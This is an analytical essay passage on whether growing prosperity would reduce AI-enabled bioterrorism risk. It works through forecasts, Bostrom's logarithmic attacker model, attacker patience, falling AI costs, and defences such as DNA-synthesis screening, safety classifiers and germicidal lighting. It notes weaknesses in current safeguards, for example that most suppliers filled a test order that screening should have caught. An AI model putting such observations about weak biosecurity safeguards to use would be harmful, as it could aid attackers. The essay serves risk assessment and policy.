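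Current forecasts suggest that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic is small, though AI could raise it. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about an epidemic of this kind that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. In a simple model of attacks by people acting alone, GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, which would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year.

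At these levels, halving the pool of willing attackers would cut GovAI's figure from 1.0 percent to about 0.5 percent and save thousands of expected lives a year. But 0.5 percent is still more than three times the risk before AI. The experts' figure would fall by less than half, because it also includes human-caused epidemics that begin with accidents.

A smaller pool of attackers would also delay the first catastrophe. In Sotos's model, the median wait is about 0.7 divided by *λ*, so halving the pool doubles the wait. If *λ* starts at 0.03, the wait grows from 23 years to 46, which could be long enough to build defences. It grows only from about six months to eleven if *λ* starts at 1.5.

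### Bostrom's estimate of 5 or 10 percent

Bostrom's estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent depends on a different uncertainty: how many people each attacker could kill, and therefore how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. He assumes that some new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, so some people will certainly use it. He thinks it roughly equally likely that one person could kill a million people, ten million, 100 million, a billion or everyone alive.

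The number of attackers needed could therefore be anything from one to thousands, with each tenfold range equally likely. One to ten is as likely as ten to 100, or 100 to 1,000. Mathematicians call this a uniform distribution on a logarithmic scale. If the possible numbers run from 1 to 10^*k*, they cover *k* powers of ten, and a pool of *R* successful attackers within that range is large enough with probability:

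log₁₀(*R*) / *k*

Halving *R* subtracts log₁₀(2), or about 0.30, from the numerator, so the probability of devastation falls by about 0.30/*k* whatever the size of the pool, as long as it stays within the range.

| Powers of ten covered (*k*) | Fall in the probability of devastation when the pool halves |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10 percentage points |
| 4 | 7.5 points |
| 5 | 6 points |
| 6 | 5 points |

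Bostrom's figures of 10 and 5 percent match *k* = 3 and *k* = 6, but these values are an inference, since he says only that the range covers "several orders of magnitude". His list of death tolls, from a million to everyone alive, covers about four orders of magnitude, which would give 7.5 points. He defines devastation to include the death of 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today. Reaching that toll would take 1,200 attackers if each killed a million people, and one if a single attacker could kill everyone, so *k* would be about 3.

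A drop in percentage points equals a drop in percent here only if devastation was almost certain to begin with. Suppose *k* is 3 and 32 attackers would succeed. The probability of devastation is then about 50 percent, and halving the pool lowers it to 40 percent, which is a drop of 10 percentage points, or a fifth of the original risk. But if all of the roughly 8,000 people in Bostrom's residual succeeded, halving their number would not lower the risk at all. The remaining 4,000 would be more than enough, since 1,200 could cause devastation even if each killed only a million people. Bostrom's 5 or 10 percent is a reasonable middle estimate for a very dangerous technology, but the formula also allows much larger and much smaller effects.

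Removing nine in ten willing attackers lowers the probability by 1/*k*, or 25 percentage points if *k* is 4, and removing 99 in 100 lowers it by 50 points. Nothing in the research on income and violence suggests that money alone could have an effect that large. If a single attacker could destroy civilization, even removing 99 in 100 might not be enough, because someone would probably remain.

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who also writes about global risks, disputes part of this in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, arguing that even an easily used weapon would probably require a minimum number of people working together. If he is right, a smaller pool of willing attackers could lower the risk much more. Suppose an attack needs five people who know one another, and each is willing or unwilling independently of the rest. Halving the share of willing people would make it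 32 times less likely that all five are willing. But groups don't form by chance. Asahara recruited followers who had no wish to kill and led a few of them to murder. AI could also do some of a team's work, so an attacker would have to persuade fewer people.

The rare-attack formula and Bostrom's argument describe different stages in the spread of a dangerous technology. While few people can use it, a fall in the share willing to attack reduces the risk almost in proportion, but the same fall reduces it much less once many people can. If AI makes such technology widely usable before abundance arrives, abundance will do much less to lower the risk.

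### Attackers who lack the patience

Both calculations could overstate the danger if few of the people willing to attack would ever start. Amodei calls this the best objection to his own warning and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. A biological attack takes months of patience and is hard to aim at the people an attacker hates.

The objection adds another factor to the formula, the share of willing people who would choose this method and keep at it. If that share is one in 100, the 1.5 attempts a year in the earlier example fall to 0.015, fewer than before AI. The abandoned plots in START's database partly support the objection, because some of those attackers turned to conventional weapons such as guns and bombs, which are quicker and more familiar.

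Amodei still considers this weak protection, partly because someone who wants to kill as many people as possible has a reason to choose biological weapons. Advances in biology might eventually let attackers target particular groups, which would remove one of these weapons' drawbacks for people driven by hatred. He would bet against an immediate attack once the means become widely available, but he sees a serious risk over millions of people and several years.

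His reply shows that the protection could fail, but not how likely that is. A factor of 100 would make a great difference, but nobody has measured it. The protection may also weaken as AI improves, because Amodei expects powerful AI to carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself, so an attacker might need less patience. Most violent people are impatient, but it would be unwise for governments and companies to rely on that.

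### AI gets cheaper faster than people get richer

Whether ability or prosperity spreads first could matter as much as how far each spreads. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost less than $5 in three years. An economy growing by 10 percent a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country, would be only a third larger after the same period.

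Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary widely with the task and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found token prices might be falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, and a second that found falls of about 25-fold on one mathematics test and 3-fold on another. Even the slowest of these falls is much faster than any country's income has ever grown. But cheaper AI doesn't create new attackers at the same rate, because the physical stages of an attack don't get cheaper by as much.

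Companies can restrict access to their newest models, but only for a limited time. Zhang cites an estimate that models whose weights anyone can download trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't update its safeguards or take it back.

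Hassabis expects a golden era of abundance in 10 or 15 years. Suppose the risk of a catastrophic attack is 1 percent a year until then, and abundance halves it after that.

| When abundance halves the yearly risk | Chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 years |
|---|---|
| Never | 18.1% |
| After ten years | 13.9% |
| Immediately | 9.5% |

A ten-year delay would cut the risk reduction from abundance by about half. The calculation also assumes that the transition creates no new attackers. If job losses or resentment of AI companies gave more people a motive to attack during those ten years, the remaining reduction would be smaller. Prosperity would reduce the risk more if it reached people early, before dangerous abilities spread.

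### Wealth and defence

Abundance can reduce the risk without changing anyone's motive, because a richer society can pay for better defences. Esvelt recommends routine genetic sequencing to detect any spreading virus, reliable protective equipment for all essential workers, and lights that kill germs indoors and appear to be harmless to people. He reports that such lights, installed overhead, can remove more than 90 percent of germs from air and surfaces in seconds.

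Defence can lower the risk more than a modest fall in motive can. If defence made each attack a tenth as deadly, devastating civilization would take ten times as many attackers. In Bostrom's framework with *k* = 4, that would lower the probability of devastation by up to 25 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for halving the number of attackers. Defence would also work against zealots with nothing to lose.

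Amodei expects less from defence, at least in biology. A disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccines and treatment require people to organize quickly on a huge scale, so much of the harm would happen before they could respond. Sotos similarly argues that even after a defence is invented, someone has to manufacture it, distribute it and decide to use it in time. Esvelt's lights and protective equipment partly avoid this problem, since they could be in place before an attack and would work against new diseases.

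Lack of money probably isn't what prevents these defences now. Esvelt estimates that they would cost a tiny fraction of existing defence budgets, so rich countries could already afford them. They might still not buy enough because, as Nielsen (2023) explains in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, safety is roughly a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little of it. Growth doesn't solve that problem, and governments would still have to choose to spend the money. Abundance would probably make the most difference in poor countries, which can't now afford to protect their populations.

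Medical advances in a richer world could also increase the number of people with dangerous skills. Sotos imagines hospitals in which about a million people worldwide routinely design viruses to treat individual cancer patients. If each of them could also cause a catastrophe, keeping the risk to 1 percent over ten years would require each person's chance of doing so in any year to be less than one in a billion. He doubts human nature allows this. Better defences would help here too, because his model counts people as able to cause a catastrophe only if their attack would get past those defences.

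### Choosing what to do

Companies and governments should not lower their estimates of misuse just because they expect people to become richer. Wealth could raise or lower the threat from the most dangerous attackers, and any effect may come late. Leaving it out of the estimates would also do little harm. If prosperity halved a 1 percent yearly risk, planners who had ignored it would have prepared for twice the real risk, which is safer than being unprepared because they counted on a benefit that never came. If researchers later find that fewer people are attempting attacks, planners can lower their estimates then.

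Threat models should also include skilled insiders. Developers worry a great deal about novices, because AI may help them most, but Amodei notes that experts could also use AI to cause more destruction. If the FBI is right about Ivins, the attacker already had a career, a laboratory and government clearance, and more prosperity would have given him little that he lacked. Bostrom suggests closer screening of people who apply to work in the laboratories where a dangerous technology first appears. If 30,000 people were able to attack and screening kept out half of those who would try, expected attempts would fall from 0.03 to 0.015 a year. Screening works only while the people with the ability are few and easy to identify, and Bostrom expects it to gain perhaps a few years.

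Limits on access to AI can also reduce the number of people able to carry out an attack. Amodei's company runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers related to biological weapons. For some models, they make up close to 5 percent of the cost of answering users. No law required companies to use such classifiers when he wrote, and he fears that competition will tempt some to drop them. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin asks which customers should have access to the most advanced models. He warns that measures against rogue actors can conflict with the need to keep surveillance from expanding beyond its original purpose.

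Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by checking both the customer and the requested sequence. These checks apply at a physical stage, so they can work even if an attacker has an unrestricted AI model. Esvelt estimates that secure, universal screening could reduce unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. In the earlier example, a hundredfold fall in the number of able people would cut attempts from 1.5 a year to 0.015. Abundance would have the same effect only if it removed the motive of 99 percent of willing people.

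Universal screening is still far off. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order that screening should have stopped, and when he wrote, US federal law did not require suppliers to screen. Screening also can't stop attacks that don't use synthetic DNA. But the study revealed a clear fault that governments can correct, and a screening law could take effect much sooner than the whole world could become prosperous.

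Ćirković would try to reduce motive directly. He argues that membership in the apocalyptic residual can change, and that researchers should study the experiences that lead people into it. He thinks totalitarianism is an important one, because it attracts some people to nihilistic ideologies and leaves others hating humanity. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. He proposes opposing totalitarian movements and deradicalizing the people they have damaged, which he says would buy time even if some attackers remained.

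A novel can't show how often this happens, and Ćirković doesn't estimate how many people deradicalization could reach. His view has some support from the finding that most recruits to violent groups in sub-Saharan Africa named abuses by security forces as their tipping point. Abadie's results are less favourable, since the most repressive countries had somewhat less terrorism than partly free ones. Like abundance, deradicalization reduces only the number of willing attackers, so the same arithmetic applies. It can, however, address hatred and humiliation, which higher incomes may leave untouched. A programme can help only people its staff can find, and someone planning an attack alone may give no sign of it.

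| Measure | What it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI access | Number of able people and their chance of success | Open models may catch up within about a year |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Number of people who can obtain materials | Suppliers that don't screen |
| Vetting laboratory staff | Motive among experts | Loses value as ability spreads |
| Deradicalization | Motive among people it reaches | May never find lone attackers |
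| Defence against disease | Deaths per attack | Has to be in place before the attack |

DNA screening and defence against disease deserve priority, because they don't depend on knowing who wants to attack or why. Limits on AI access can give governments time to put both in place. Bostrom argues that the most dangerous technologies would also require intensive surveillance of everyone, so that police could stop attackers while they were still preparing. Ćirković replies that surveillance on that scale could become totalitarian and create more people who want to destroy society. If surveillance stopped half of all attacks but doubled the number of attackers, as many attacks would succeed as before.
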